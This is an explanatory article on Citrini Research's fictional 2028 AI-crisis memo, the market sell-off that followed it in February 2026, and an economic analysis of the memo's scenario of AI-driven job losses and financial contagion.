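# Why a fictional scenario from Citrini Research moved financial markets in February 2026

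## What did Citrini publish, and who was behind it?

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI succeeds so well that office workers lose their jobs en masse and the stock market crashes. On Monday the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed more than 1 percent down, as Fahrutdinov reported in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*. Shares in several companies named in the memo, including the food delivery service DoorDash, fell much further.

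Citrini Research sells investment ideas. It describes its field as "thematic equity investing and global macro trading", which means picking shares that stand to gain from one broad trend and trading on the direction of whole economies. James van Geelen started the firm in 2023 as a newsletter on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. By February 2026 it had more than 119,000 subscribers, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and about ten people worked there. A basic paid subscription cost $999, according to Garcia's MarketWatch column *This top stock-picker spotted Nvidia and GLP-1s early*, published the month before the memo. Professional stock pickers knew the firm well, but few other people did. Three days after the memo came out, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) still called it "lesser-known".

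Van Geelen, who was 33, came to finance from other fields. He took degrees in biology and psychology at UCLA, worked as a paramedic in Los Angeles, and in 2013 started an alternative healthcare business that a private equity firm bought in 2018. (Hidden Forces' *Are We About to Enter the First White-Collar Recession?* (2025), the page for a podcast interview with him, says he left medical school, while Fahrutdinov says he failed to get in.) After the sale he invested his own money. His reputation rests on a series of early calls, the best known about Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. Fahrutdinov writes that van Geelen had announced a short position in the bank's shares some months earlier. In a short position, an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less after the price falls. Garcia describes a different bet, on interest rate options that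 rose from 2 cents to 93 cents when the bank failed. Van Geelen also claims that his portfolio has gained more than 200 percent since May 2023, a figure that admirers such as Garcia repeat as fact.

Van Geelen had discussed a coming white-collar recession before the memo, in an April 2025 Hidden Forces interview. In January 2026 his recommended shares included the advertising group WPP, which Garcia said was attractive because AI could let it dismiss a fifth of its staff and keep its revenue. In the memo, van Geelen extended this argument for buying one company to a scenario in which every company uses AI to cut staff.

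The push to do so came from Alap Shah, the memo's co-author. Shah studied economics at Harvard, as Das notes in *Meet Alap Shah* (2026), and ran Sentieo, a search tool for financial analysts, from 2011 to 2020. According to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What's Coming*, he had earlier held investment jobs at the hedge fund Citadel and at Viking Global. He also co-founded LittleBird, which makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He works mainly at Lotus Technology Management, a fund that buys shares it expects to rise and shorts others. Lotus was already shorting companies it expected AI to disrupt. Van Geelen said Citrini had no short positions in DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all of which the memo names.

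According to the acknowledgements, Shah contributed the idea and Citrini wrote the text. Shah also wrote two companion essays, the second of which sets out policies for workers displaced by AI. Far fewer people have discussed these essays than the scenario itself.

### A memo from the future

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is subtitled "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". Its dateline replaces 22 February 2026 with 30 June 2028, and the authors write as if looking back from the later date. In the scenario, unemployment has just come in at 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak, and the firm is using its quarterly letter to clients to explain how it happened. The tone is dry and a little smug, as is usual in such letters, and the authors remark in an aside that they are "somehow, still in business".

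Much of the memo's effect comes from invented news. Headlines in capitals interrupt the text, each with an outlet and a date. In one, attributed to Bloomberg and dated October 2026, ServiceNow reports slower growth and cuts 15 percent of its workforce, and its shares fall 18 percent. Another, attributed to the Financial Times and dated September 2027, reports a default by Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. Others are attributed to Reuters and the rating agency Moody's, and the memo includes an invented remark by Kevin Warsh, as chair of the Federal Reserve, at an emergency meeting. The memo mixes these inventions with real events. Two private equity firms did buy Zendesk in 2022, for $10.2 billion, with the help of a very large loan, but the default is made up, and the text doesn't mark where fact ends and fiction begins. DoorDash, American Express and several card lenders appear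 with their ticker symbols, the codes under which traders buy and sell shares, so readers who wanted to act on the memo could see which shares to trade.

Citrini was open that the scenario was fictional. The preface states: "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Its stated aim is to explore a possibility that others have neglected and to leave readers better prepared for it. The ending steps out of the fiction and reminds readers that it is February 2026, that the S&P 500 is near its record high and that the feedback loops described "have not begun". The economist Paul Krugman compared the affair to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which presented a Martian invasion as live reporting and frightened thousands of Americans. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he points out that Welles's programme also told listeners now and then that it was drama.

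However, the closing lines go beyond a disclaimer and make some vague predictions. Citrini's authors write that they are certain some of the scenario will not come true, and "equally certain" that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. They also say the premium that human intelligence earns "will narrow". A reader could fairly conclude that they doubted the scenario's dates more than its direction.

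### How likely did the authors think it was?

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability attached. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, without claiming that it is the most likely one. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but a scenario is useless only if it could not happen or if thinking it through would not change what the reader does. Van Geelen defended the memo on this ground on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in an interview recorded on 27 February and released the next day. According to StationLM's transcript of the episode, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he said that an investor shown ten scenarios does not mind if nine are wrong, provided that one makes money.

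In the same interview he put a number on it, "maybe 10, 15 percent". His own base case, he said, was probably closer to the views of the memo's critics than to the memo. He also thought that the real disruption would take 5 to 15 years, where the memo allows about two. So the memo describes what investors call a tail risk, an outcome thought unlikely but very costly if it happens. (Draw the possible outcomes as a curve from worst to best, and the extremes are its thin ends. The preface speaks of "left tail risks" because the bad end is by custom on the left.)

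Van Geelen's 10 or 15 percent was probably the chance of the general outcome, a fast AI boom that ends in a slump. It looks far too high as the chance that unemployment, defaults and house prices all go as written by mid-2028, because every further detail makes a story less probable. The episode's hosts brought up a rival estimate from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. A contract there on "the Citrini scenario" was trading at 11.6 percent. It would pay out if at least three of five things happened: unemployment above 10 percent, a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500, a drop of more than 10 percent in home prices, a labour share below half of national income, and falling consumer prices. None of the conditions involves AI, and an ordinary financial crash could meet most of them, as came up on the programme, so the near agreement between the two numbers is weak support for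 either.

Shah sounded less detached in a television interview on 24 February, which Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) covers. He described a scenario in which 5 percent of white-collar workers could lose their jobs within 18 months, and called for a tax on the gains from AI to reduce the harm.

### From Sunday to Monday

Citrini made the memo free to read, and by Monday morning it was a main topic of conversation among investors. A strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before fears about AI hit software shares and then financial ones. The strategist repeated the common view that the memo was the immediate cause of the decline, but admitted knowing the memo only from news articles.

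News articles did not always distinguish between a scenario and a forecast. At 11.30 that morning, New York time, Fortune published a long summary under a headline about "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming". In that summary, *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, Lichtenberg (2026) calls the memo a hypothetical thought exercise but also writes that "Citrini forecasts" the layoffs. Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* more precisely described the memo as an analysis of left-tail outcomes, though its headline tied the memo directly to the selling.

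The same day, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American subprime mortgages before the 2008 crash, shared the memo on X with the words "And you think I'm bearish." *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI* (Suresh, 2026) dates the post to Monday but gives no time, so it may have contributed to the selling or come after it. By Tuesday, Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) was reporting that long-running arguments among technologists and economists were getting wider attention and being discussed as near-term risks.

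It is uncertain how many people saw the memo. Linas says in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an undated newsletter, that 16 million people read it on X. Van Geelen spoke of 30 million views on 27 February. The later Hidden Forces page on Shah lists only 4.5 million "impressions" for the whole series of essays. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, not that they read the memo's several thousand words. The memo's reach was also not exceptional. An essay on AI and jobs by Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had appeared earlier in the month and had 85 million views by 28 February, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*.

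Its readers probably mattered more. Joe Weisenthal, an Odd Lots host, described research firms taking calls from clients who managed a hundred billion dollars and were worried about a Substack post. Banks and economists spent the week publishing replies. Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would not have made the piece free if he had known shares would react, and he said on Odd Lots that he would have left out individual companies' names.

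He also explained there why he wrote it. Since the start of the year, bonds had risen while shares in software, financial technology and private equity firms had fallen. Citrini looks for "the cohesive narrative that can connect disparate market moves", and the memo was its attempt at one. Part of the story was therefore an explanation of losses that investors had already taken.

### What a share price has to do with 2028

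A memo about 2028 can matter to a share price in 2026 because a share is a claim on profits that a company has yet to earn. In the textbook account, the price is the sum of the profits that investors expect in each future year, with later years counting for less because money due later is worth less than money now:

P = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + E₃/(1 + r)³ + …

E₁ is the profit per share expected next year, E₂ the profit the year after, and so on, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. If everyone expects a company to earn $10 a share forever and r is 10 percent, a share is worth $100. Investors might then come to see a 10 percent chance that an AI rival will wipe out the company's profits after the fifth year. The share would be worth only about $38 in that case, so its price should drop to about $94 (nine-tenths of 100 plus one-tenth of 38), even though this year's and next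 year's profits have not changed.

Subscription software is unusually open to this sort of revision. Companies such as ServiceNow charge a yearly fee for their programs, often per employee who uses them, and investors have paid high prices for the shares because customers nearly always renew. Most of the shares' value therefore depends on renewals many years away. If an AI agent can write a passable substitute in a few weeks, or if the customer needs fewer employees, investors have reason to doubt those later renewals first.

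Lenders have relied on the renewals too. Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than by banks or the public bond market. Citrini put the total at more than $2.5 trillion by 2026. Much of it had gone into software and technology deals, many of them buyouts priced on the assumption that rapid growth would never end.

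## How does the scenario get from better AI to a financial crisis?

The crisis in the memo starts with software renewals. In the memo, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became good enough in late 2025 for one competent developer to copy the main functions of a typical business program within weeks. The copy would have flaws, but a manager facing a $500,000 renewal could reasonably ask why the company did not build its own. In one example, a supplier expects a large company to accept its usual 5 percent price rise. The buyer mentions talks with OpenAI about replacing the product, and the supplier agrees to a 30 percent discount even though the buyer has not replaced anything.

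Job cuts at ServiceNow's customers also reduce its sales. A client that dismisses 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its ServiceNow licences, which are sold per employee. In the memo's invented results for the third quarter of 2026, growth in the value of ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23 to 14 percent. The company responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. The memo contrasts this with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted the technologies that overtook them. In the scenario, threatened companies have to adopt AI and become its most eager buyers, and the savings from each round of job cuts pay for the tools that make the next round possible.

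### Agents that do the shopping

In the memo, the damage spreads from early 2027 to companies that stand between buyers and sellers. These companies profit from what Citrini calls "friction". People lack time, get bored, stick with brands they know and accept a poor price to avoid a few more clicks. A free shopping agent from Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, sets off the change, and within weeks every major AI assistant has something similar. The agents run in the background on phones and look for better deals without being asked.

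Travel booking sites suffer early, because putting together flights and hotels is a simple job for an AI agent. Insurers lose the 15 to 20 percent of premiums that came from customers who renewed without shopping around. In big cities, the commission for a home buyer's estate agent drops from between 2.5 and 3 percent to under 1 percent. Coding agents let dozens of DoorDash's rivals launch delivery apps that pass 90 to 95 percent of the fee on to the driver, and customers' own AI agents check all of the apps before ordering. DoorDash had benefited from customers' habit of opening its app, summed up in the scenario as "you're hungry, you're lazy, this is the app on your home screen", but AI agents don't order out of habit.

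Next, the AI agents in the memo start avoiding card fees by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep each one worth a dollar. A merchant who accepts a card gives up 2 to 3 percent of the price, mostly to the bank that issued the card. In April 2027 Mastercard reports that growth in card purchases has slowed from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, and its shares drop 9 percent the next day. American Express does worst, because its customers are the professionals who are losing their jobs and its income depends on the fees that agents avoid.

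Mastercard's revenue in that invented report is still 6 percent higher than a year before, and ServiceNow is still winning new business. Slower growth is enough to bring such shares down. This part of the chain matters less to the wider economy than its length in the memo suggests, because a delivery fee that DoorDash no longer collects stays with the customer or the driver, who can spend it. The harm to the economy comes when these companies, too, respond by cutting staff.

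### Fewer salaries, less spending

Those cuts feed what Citrini calls the displacement spiral, in which AI replaces workers, the workers spend less, and companies with weaker sales buy more AI to cut more jobs. Citrini expects a large effect because the workers losing jobs are white-collar. By its figures, white-collar employees make up half of American employment and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without), and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending.

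The scenario's example is a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce who earns $180,000 a year. She loses her job, spends six months looking for another, and then starts driving for Uber, where she earns $45,000. She competes with existing drivers, which pushes their pay down. Former colleagues who still have jobs see what happened to her and save more.

The spending figures show little of this at first because high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. By the time the official data worsen, the decline is well under way. In the memo, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 in the third quarter, the highest since April 2020.

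In the scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. If white-collar workers account for 75 percent of this spending, losing 2 percent of those jobs would reduce it by only about 1.5 percent, even if the people who lost them stopped all their discretionary spending. The rest of the fall has to come from job losses among higher-paid workers and from caution among those who keep their jobs. The memo includes both effects but gives no estimate for either.

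Citrini addresses the objection that past technologies destroyed jobs but also created others. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. Citrini replies that each of those new jobs needed a human, whereas a general AI also improves at the tasks displaced workers would move to. The rest of the scenario depends on this claim. In the memo, some new jobs do appear, such as AI safety researcher and infrastructure technician, but dozens of old jobs disappear for each new one.

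### Why the authors see "no natural brake"

An ordinary recession helps bring about its own recovery. For example, when builders put up too many houses, they stop building, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans lead them to build again. The AI boom might slow in the same way, because companies that sell less have less money to spend on AI.

Citrini Research gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI spending quadruples, but its total bill falls from $105 million to $90 million. Companies most want such savings when sales are weak, so in the scenario a recession speeds up the AI purchases that caused it. Chip makers and data centres keep growing while their customers' customers run short of cash.

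However, a loop can feed itself and still come to rest. Suppose that a first round of layoffs removes $1 of wages, and that companies respond to the lost sales by cutting another g dollars of wages. The round after that removes g², and so on:

total lost wages = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.5, the first lost dollar leads to a total loss of two dollars, and the process stops. The losses grow without limit only if g is 1 or more. The size of g depends on how much of their old pay laid-off workers earn back, how much of that pay they used to spend, how much of the extra profit the owners spend, and how readily companies lay people off when sales are weak. The memo contains no estimate of g. It does give a second reason for the decline to continue, which is that AI improves every quarter and causes new layoffs that would have happened even if sales had held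 up. Even with g at 0.5, the slump would deepen for as long as these new layoffs outpaced new jobs. "No natural brake" is therefore mainly a claim that AI improves faster than displaced people find comparable work.

Companies might also see the danger and hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, take up the phrase "no natural brake", citing Shah, and ask why sensible firms would race towards a cliff that all of them can see. They imagine N identical firms in one industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that gives a worker's task to AI saves s, the difference between the wage w and the cost of the AI. The industry as a whole loses some sales, because the worker has less to spend:

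ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. The firm that dismissed the worker bears only ℓ/N of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest. The model also has a cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises with each further task at a rate k. From this Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive how much of its work each firm hands to AI, and how much it would hand over if all the firms could agree to maximise their joint profits:

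competing firms: (s − ℓ/N)/k

firms acting together: (s − ℓ)/k

In their illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 percent of lost pay. On a wage of $100, s is then $70 and ℓ is $35. With ten firms and a k of 100, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its work, although all ten would profit most at 35 percent. Their profits rise by about $1.20 for every $100 job they started with, compared with about $6.10 at 35 percent. No firm can gain by automating less on its own, because its rivals would collect nine tenths of the sales it saved.

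The model gives good support to one part of the memo, the idea that companies can each act sensibly and all end up worse off. It doesn't support the memo's spiral, because its firms choose only once how much to automate, and the rising cost of integrating more AI stops them at 66.5 percent automation. The basic version also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions, they still find too much automation, though it begins later with flexible wages.

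Few things affect the outcome more than how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy with a similar loop, and demand there does not fall if displaced workers quickly replace all their earnings in other local jobs. Jobs in another region do not help local firms, because the workers then spend their wages there. Citrini's former product manager recovers 25 percent of her pay, close to the 30 percent in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration. If people like her typically recovered 80 or 90 percent, the memo's spiral would be much weaker.

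Central banks could also limit the downturn. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. But in their model, looser monetary policy can turn that slump into a boom, although it makes the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment harder. Citrini accepts that lower interest rates would help borrowers and banks, but doubts they would save many jobs when an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of a product manager earning $180,000 a year.

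### What Ghost GDP means

Ghost GDP is Citrini's phrase for output that counts towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, but does not reach households as income they spend. Citrini imagines a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The work still counts towards GDP, but the 10,000 salaries that paid for lunches, rent and holidays are gone.

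The idea explains why nobody in the memo reacts in time. In October 2026 job openings are 15 percent lower than a year earlier, but productivity and profits are excellent and the stock market is at its peak. Bond investors notice first, and the yield on ten-year government debt falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent over four months.

A simple formula makes the idea measurable:

Ghost GDP gap = growth of output − growth of labour income

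If output grows by 5 percent in a year and workers' total pay grows by 2 percent, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks by about 3 percent. In the memo, the labour share falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent four years later. That implies output growing about 4.9 percentage points a year faster than pay (the natural logarithm of 56/46, divided by four). By the memo's figures, the share had taken 50 years to fall from 64 to 56 percent, which implies a gap of less than 0.3 points a year. The scenario therefore requires the labour share to fall about 18 times as fast as it did over those 50 years.

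The gap may need to be even larger. *Modeling ghost GDP*, a later working paper from the group PDI, puts the labour share of American output outside farming at 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This seems to be the same measure as the memo's 56 percent. For the share to fall from 54.1 to 46 percent by mid-2028, the gap would have to average about 7 points a year.

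Workers' total pay can still rise when the gap is large. During the memo's boom, output grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate before inflation. At 6 percent growth and a gap of 4.9 points, total pay would rise by about 1 percent a year, which is a loss after inflation but not a collapse. For pay to fall in dollars, output growth has to slow as well, as it does in the memo starting in 2027.

How much spending falls depends on what the owners of AI do with their gains. Suppose that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 40 cents. If the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, household spending falls from 68 to 63 cents for every dollar the economy produces. This 5-cent drop equals the 10-point fall in the labour share multiplied by the difference between the two spending rates, so spending would not fall if owners spent at the same rate as workers. Prices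 also matter. Lichtenberg pointed out in his summary of the memo that AI should make many things cheaper, so a smaller income would buy more.

### Loans, insurers and mortgages

In the memo, the deep recession becomes a financial crisis because lenders had relied on the same renewals and salaries.

The first loans to go bad are those to software companies owned by private equity firms, which buy whole companies largely with borrowed money. No market sets a daily price for these loans or companies, so the funds that hold them estimate the values themselves. In the memo, the funds lower their estimates from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, while similar companies trade on the stock market at about 50. In April 2027 Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt at 14 software companies. AI agents can now settle customers' complaints without the software Zendesk sells for that purpose, so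 Zendesk then breaks the terms of its $5 billion buyout loan, and the loan's value falls to 58 cents on the dollar.

In the scenario, most people expect private credit funds to survive this because their investors commit money for seven to ten years, unlike bank depositors, who can bring down a bank in days by asking for their money back. But the funds are vulnerable because some of their money comes from life insurers. Apollo, KKR and Brookfield, three large investment managers, each bought one. These insurers sell annuities, contracts under which a saver pays in now and receives an income later, and they put the savings into loans that their parent companies arrange. Once the loans start to default, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against losses, so they must raise money or sell assets while prices are falling. Some insurers have also passed risks to sister companies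 in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so for a time nobody can tell who will bear the losses. Apollo's shares fall 22 percent in two days, and in November 2027 the whole market crashes.

Very little of this part depends on AI. A sharp rise in interest rates that bankrupted the same software companies would put the same insurers in financial difficulty. In the memo, AI causes many borrowers to fail at the same time.

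Mortgages are the larger worry, since Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Unlike the subprime borrowers whose loans led to the 2008 crisis, the borrowers in the memo could afford their mortgages when they signed. They put down 20 percent and had credit scores of around 780 out of 850, but then their incomes fell. American lenders have traditionally wanted housing costs to stay below about 28 percent of a borrower's income. For the product manager earning $180,000, that limit would be $50,400 a year, which is more than she later earns as a driver.

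By June 2028, home prices are down 11 percent from a year earlier in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin. Late mortgage payments are rising in these cities, but nationally they remain far below 2008 levels. The memo therefore ends before any mortgage crisis.

In the scenario, the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 in October 2026, then falls 38 percent to about 4,960. The authors add that if the mortgage market cracks later in 2028, the total fall could rival the 57 percent of the last financial crisis and take the index to around 3,500. Some reports led with this worse case, even though the scenario itself was already unlikely. On the Monday morning after publication, Turakhiya (2026) wrote in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* that the index could plunge to 3,500, and mentioned neither the 38 percent fall nor the condition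 about mortgages.

*Modeling ghost GDP* estimates the effects of such a chain more fully, using four scenarios in which unemployment is 4.4, 10, 15 or 20 percent. In the mildest, the number of jobs stays the same, but about 16 million workers move into insecure gig work. Their combined pay falls by roughly $160 billion, GDP shrinks by 1 percent, and shares lose 20 to 25 percent. In the harshest, GDP shrinks by 11.5 percent and shares lose between 83 and 96 percent, a fall on the scale of 1929 to 1932. Citrini's 38 percent fall in shares is well within this range. Defaults on household debt range from at least $133 billion in the mildest case to as much as $963 billion in the harshest. But the unemployment rates are assumptions, so the results show only how much investors and lenders would lose if AI displaced that many people, not whether it will. A 20 percent fall in shares also looks very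 large for a 1 percent fall in GDP.

### Falling tax receipts and two imaginary bills

Governments usually soften a recession by paying more in benefits while collecting less in tax. Citrini argues that this would be harder in its scenario because the American government gets most of its revenue from taxes on pay. In the scenario, federal receipts in the first quarter of 2028 are 12 percent below official projections. Spending on unemployment benefits also doesn't fall after a year or two, as it normally would, because the people receiving them may never return to similar work.

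Politicians in the memo are debating two fictional bills. The "Transition Economy Act" would make direct payments to displaced workers, funded by government borrowing and a tax on the computing power that runs AI models. The "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a claim on the AI industry's earnings, something between a state investment fund and a royalty, and pay households the proceeds as dividends. Neither has passed by June 2028. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that a computing tax would hand the lead to China, while the left fears that the AI companies will write the tax to suit themselves.

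The second bill resembles a real proposal by the memo's co-author, Shah, whose second companion essay sets out what he calls the American Prosperity Compact. According to Hidden Forces, the measures he expects to become necessary include new corporate taxes and an AI dividend fund. So the memo also works as an argument for acting on his ideas before a crisis.

A tax on AI might raise far too little to replace the lost consumer spending. In *Modeling ghost GDP*, a 3 percent tax on AI companies' revenue would bring in $90 billion a year if that revenue reached $3 trillion. That would replace at most 35 percent of the lost spending in the mildest scenario and 3 percent in the harshest. If a tenth of workers were displaced, about the level of unemployment in the memo, AI revenue would have to reach about $36 trillion for the tax to replace all the lost spending, which is more than the American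 economy produces in a year. The memo gives no rate for its own tax, and a much higher rate would raise more.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax for a different reason. In their model, payments such as a universal basic income raise living standards but leave each firm with the same incentive to automate. A tax on each automated task would reduce that incentive. It should equal the sales that rivals lose when the firm automates the task, which in the ten-firm example above comes to $31.50 for every $100 of wages. The revenue could pay for retraining, and if that helped workers recover more of their old pay, the right tax would fall over time.

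### The companies in the memo

The memo ties almost every step of the chain to real companies. Any test of whether it moved share prices has to start with those companies and what happens to each of them in the story.

| Group | Companies | What happens in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Business software | ServiceNow, Monday.com, Asana, Zapier, Zendesk | Customers demand discounts and cancel seats; ServiceNow's shares fall 18 percent; Zendesk defaults |
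| Delivery and rides | DoorDash, Uber (mainly through Uber Eats) | New rivals and shopping agents wipe out most of their margins |
| Cards and card lending | Mastercard, Visa, American Express, Synchrony, Capital One, Discover | Agents avoid card fees; Mastercard's shares fall 9 percent in a day; Visa's fall too but recover part of the loss; the other four fall more than 10 percent over some weeks |
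| Private credit and private equity | Apollo, KKR, Brookfield, Blackstone, Blue Owl, HPS, Hellman & Friedman, Permira | Software loans and buyouts go bad; Apollo's shares fall 22 percent in two days, and those of KKR and Brookfield follow |
| Indian IT services | TCS, Infosys, Wipro | Clients cancel contracts because AI agents write code more cheaply |
| Winners | Nvidia, TSMC, GE Vernova | Nvidia reports record revenue; TSMC's chip factories run at over 95 percent of capacity; GE Vernova sells all the power turbines it can make until 2040 |

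The memo gives some companies much larger roles than others. DoorDash gets several paragraphs and the label "poster child", while Monday.com and Asana appear in half a sentence. Blackstone and Blue Owl appear mainly as lenders to Zendesk, and Salesforce only as the product manager's former employer. Investors also could not trade shares in every company named. Zapier and Zendesk had no listed shares in February 2026, and Discover, which the memo gives its own ticker symbol, had belonged to Capital One since May 2025.

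Investors also could not buy shares in some of the biggest winners on the stock market, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private companies. In the memo, their founders and early investors grow enormously rich, while protesters block their San Francisco offices for three weeks. The economies of Taiwan and South Korea also gain in the memo because both supply the AI industry. India is the main example of a country that loses. It earns more than $200 billion a year from IT services. In the scenario, when foreign clients turn to coding agents, the rupee falls 18 percent against the dollar in four months and the government opens early talks with the International Monetary Fund.

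## Why did investors already fear that AI agents would replace whole companies?

Shares in many of the companies named in the memo had been falling for weeks before it appeared. From late January to 20 February 2026, investors sold shares in one industry after another because they thought AI might replace the companies in it. Jeffrey Favuzza, on the trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, called the selling of software shares the "SaaSpocalypse", according to Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’*. SaaS is short for "software as a service", which means programs that customers rent over the internet. Once the selling had spread, Jade Rahmani, an analyst at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, called it the "AI scare trade", according to Freund and Bonilla Ramos's *Real estate services stocks sink in latest ‘AI scare trade’*.

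### Three weeks of selling

The first big drop, on Thursday 29 January, followed company results rather than an AI launch. SAP, a German maker of business software, fell more than 16 percent after giving a weak outlook for its cloud business. ServiceNow fell about 10 percent even though it forecast more subscription revenue than analysts expected, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over* (2026). By then, a fund that holds American software shares was about 22 percent below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. Microsoft lost 10 percent the same day for a different reason. It had reported record AI spending and slower cloud growth, and investors doubted that the spending would pay off soon, according to Semafor's *Tech stocks fall on AI spending jitters* (2026).

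In January, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office tasks, and on Friday 30 January it added 11 plug-ins for particular kinds of work. The legal plug-in reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements, as Goodman explains in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. On Tuesday 3 February, investors sold shares in the owners of the big legal databases, then in software companies generally. Easton, Ren and Reinicke write in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* that traders traced the selling to a page on Anthropic's website. The company's site advised users to have licensed attorneys review everything the legal tool produced. OpenAI followed with Frontier, its own agent system for companies, and Fortune (2026) called the two launches a "one-two punch".

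By 5 February, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had lost more than $1 trillion in about a week. *Rout deepens on Wall Street as tech, crypto slide* (Nazareth, 2026) lists fear for software companies as one cause, alongside weak jobs data and doubts about big technology companies' spending.

Insurance brokers' shares fell on Monday 9 February, after the online insurance marketplace Insurify launched an app that compares car insurance prices inside ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI approved an app from the Spanish insurer Tuio that gives home insurance quotes, according to Leader's Edge's *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026). Shares in the broker Willis Towers Watson had their worst day since November 2008, according to Hughes's *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (2026). But the S&P 500 rose 0.5 percent that day, according to Divine's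 *Stock Shock*, so investors were selling brokers' shares rather than shares in general.

Wealth managers' shares fell next, on Tuesday, after Altruist, a little-known startup that serves financial advisers, added tax planning to its AI assistant, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). On Wednesday investors sold shares in companies that let and manage commercial property, though this time no one could identify a product that had prompted the selling. Investors worried partly that AI might do the property firms' own work and partly that demand for offices might fall if companies employed fewer people.

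On Thursday 12 February, Algorhythm Holdings, a $6 million company that used to sell karaoke machines, triggered a sell-off by announcing that its freight platform let customers handle 300 to 400 percent more goods without a matching increase in staff. Shares in trucking and logistics companies plunged, as did those of freight groups in Europe, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'*.

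The S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent that Thursday, to 6,832.76, but stayed near its late-January record. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes investors selling shares in companies likely to lose out to AI, but some of the decline had other causes. Cisco, which makes network equipment, dropped 12.3 percent after warning of thinner profit margins, which analysts suspected were due to rising memory chip prices. Gold, silver and cryptocurrencies also fell sharply, which fear of competition from AI agents does not explain.

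Cybersecurity shares fell last, on Friday 20 February, two days before the memo. Anthropic had introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in a program's code and suggests repairs. Older scanners compare code with a list of known faults. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), Claude instead traces how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and distributing software, lost nearly a quarter of its value, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Several of these shares kept falling on Monday, when investors could also react to the memo.

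| Date | News that came first | Falls in share prices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's plug-ins for Claude Cowork | LegalZoom nearly 20 percent, Thomson Reuters about 15, RELX 14, Wolters Kluwer 13; a group of US software shares 6 | Goodman; Easton and colleagues |
| 9 February | Insurance apps inside ChatGPT | Willis Towers Watson 12 percent, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9, Aon 9.3 | Hughes |
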